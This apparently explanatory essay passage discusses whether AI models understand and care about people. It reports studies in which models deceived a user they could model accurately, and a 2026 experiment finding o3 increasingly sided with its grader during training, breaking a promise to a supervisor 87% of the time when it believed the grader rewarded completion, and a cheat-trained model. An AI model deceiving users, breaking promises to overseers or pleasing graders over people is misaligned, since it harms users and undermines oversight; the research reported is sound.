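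In the main test, Bob wanted the same object as the models did, so the result does not show that they understood him better. A model that assumed Bob shared its goal would have been right. If he had wanted the cheap object, the same model might have sent him to the wrong room, much as the 14-month-olds offered crackers to someone who liked broccoli. Carauleanu and colleagues suggest that future training could increase the overlap between a model's representations of its own preferences and the user's. This could lead to false projection if the model achieved the overlap by representing the user's preferences as identical to its own.

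Kuhn and colleagues later called the method "primarily intuition-driven" and noted that it depends on finding the representations of self and other inside a model. They hope to overcome this limitation with Artificial Empathy.

### Understanding and caring

Carauleanu and colleagues also checked whether the models could still tell Bob's beliefs from their own. The model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, and the model had to state where Bob thought it was. Before the overlap training, all three models answered correctly every time, yet two of them deceived Bob in every trial of the main test. This shows that a model can track what someone believes and still mislead them. It does not show that the models were malicious, because the prompt had given them a reason to deceive Bob.

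Villin and Dimitrakakis's formula for altruism separates understanding another agent from caring about it if the agent has only an estimate, r̂₂, of the other's reward. Understanding is the accuracy of r̂₂, and caring is the size and sign of λ₁, the agent's level of altruism. Either can change without the other. Suppose an agent knows that another would give up as much as 10 points to avoid lava. It could warn the other agent, or it could block the only safe path and demand 9 points to move aside. A more accurate estimate of the penalty would make both the help and the extortion more effective.

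An agent that cares about others without understanding them can also harm them. For example, an artificial chef with wrong estimates sometimes made its partner worse off when it became more altruistic. A method for separating shared from agent-specific rewards could help a machine understand people better, but a designer would still have to give the machine a reason to use that understanding for people's benefit.

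### What trained models may have in common

People also need to infer the objectives of AI systems. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that they cannot do this from behaviour alone. They need an extra assumption, and a natural one is that the system is like them. Someone who sees an AI system keep a promise may conclude that it values honesty, but the system may have kept it only because it expected a reward.

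Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. Developers train many models with a *grader*, an automated process that scores their outputs. A model that does what its developers intend and one that tries to please the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore made the model believe that the two conflict:

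1. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, according to which the grader prefers one behaviour and the developer prefers the opposite.
2. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference.

This resembles changing the task in repeated IRL, except that it changes the model's beliefs about what earns reward instead of the reward itself.

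The method was first tested on models trained to please a known party. It correctly identified the party in most tests, although a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests.

They then applied it to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. In coding tasks, they used neutral preferences, such as for single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later stages sided more with the grader against users, developers and a fictional EU law. Behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

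In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards completing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

An observer who saw only the right-hand column might think that training made the model more honest. Suppose the observer considers two possibilities equally likely. Either the model is honest and keeps the promise 95% of the time, whatever it believes the grader rewards, or it behaves like the late model in the table. If the model keeps its promise when it believes the grader rewards honesty, the probability that it is honest rises only from 50% to 51%. If it keeps its promise when it believes the grader rewards completing the task, the probability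 rises to 88%.

Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on tasks where it learned to cheat. In the comparison of two coding styles, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

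*Physics of RL* suggests why such a motive might spread. In its simplified mathematical model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Writing code, solving equations and answering questions have different goals, but each task has a grader, so a model can earn reward in all of them by trying to satisfy the grader.

Together, these results suggest that trained models may share a tendency to please a grader rather than to avoid harm, though neither work tested this. Højmark and colleagues' evidence that reward-seeking increases during training comes from a single run of one family of models. They used mostly short coding tasks and did not measure some influences on behaviour, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models. They cite signs that Anthropic's Claude models also represent graders internally, but those findings show awareness of graders more than a desire to please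 them.

If the inference is right, a person who assumes that an AI system shares the human aversion to harm may badly misread it. An AI system that assumed others were like itself might predict other trained models well but people poorly. Even trained models could behave differently from one another despite their shared motive, because their graders may reward different things.

No published study appears to have tested the split into shared and agent-specific rewards on deployed AI systems. A starting point could be Højmark and colleagues' method, which they note can also measure dispositions other than reward-seeking. Researchers could train copies of several companies' models to believe that a certain action hurts users, and other copies to believe that it is harmless, while keeping all the copies' beliefs about the grader the same. If every company's models avoided the action more when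 they believed that it hurt users, that would be evidence of a shared aversion to harm.
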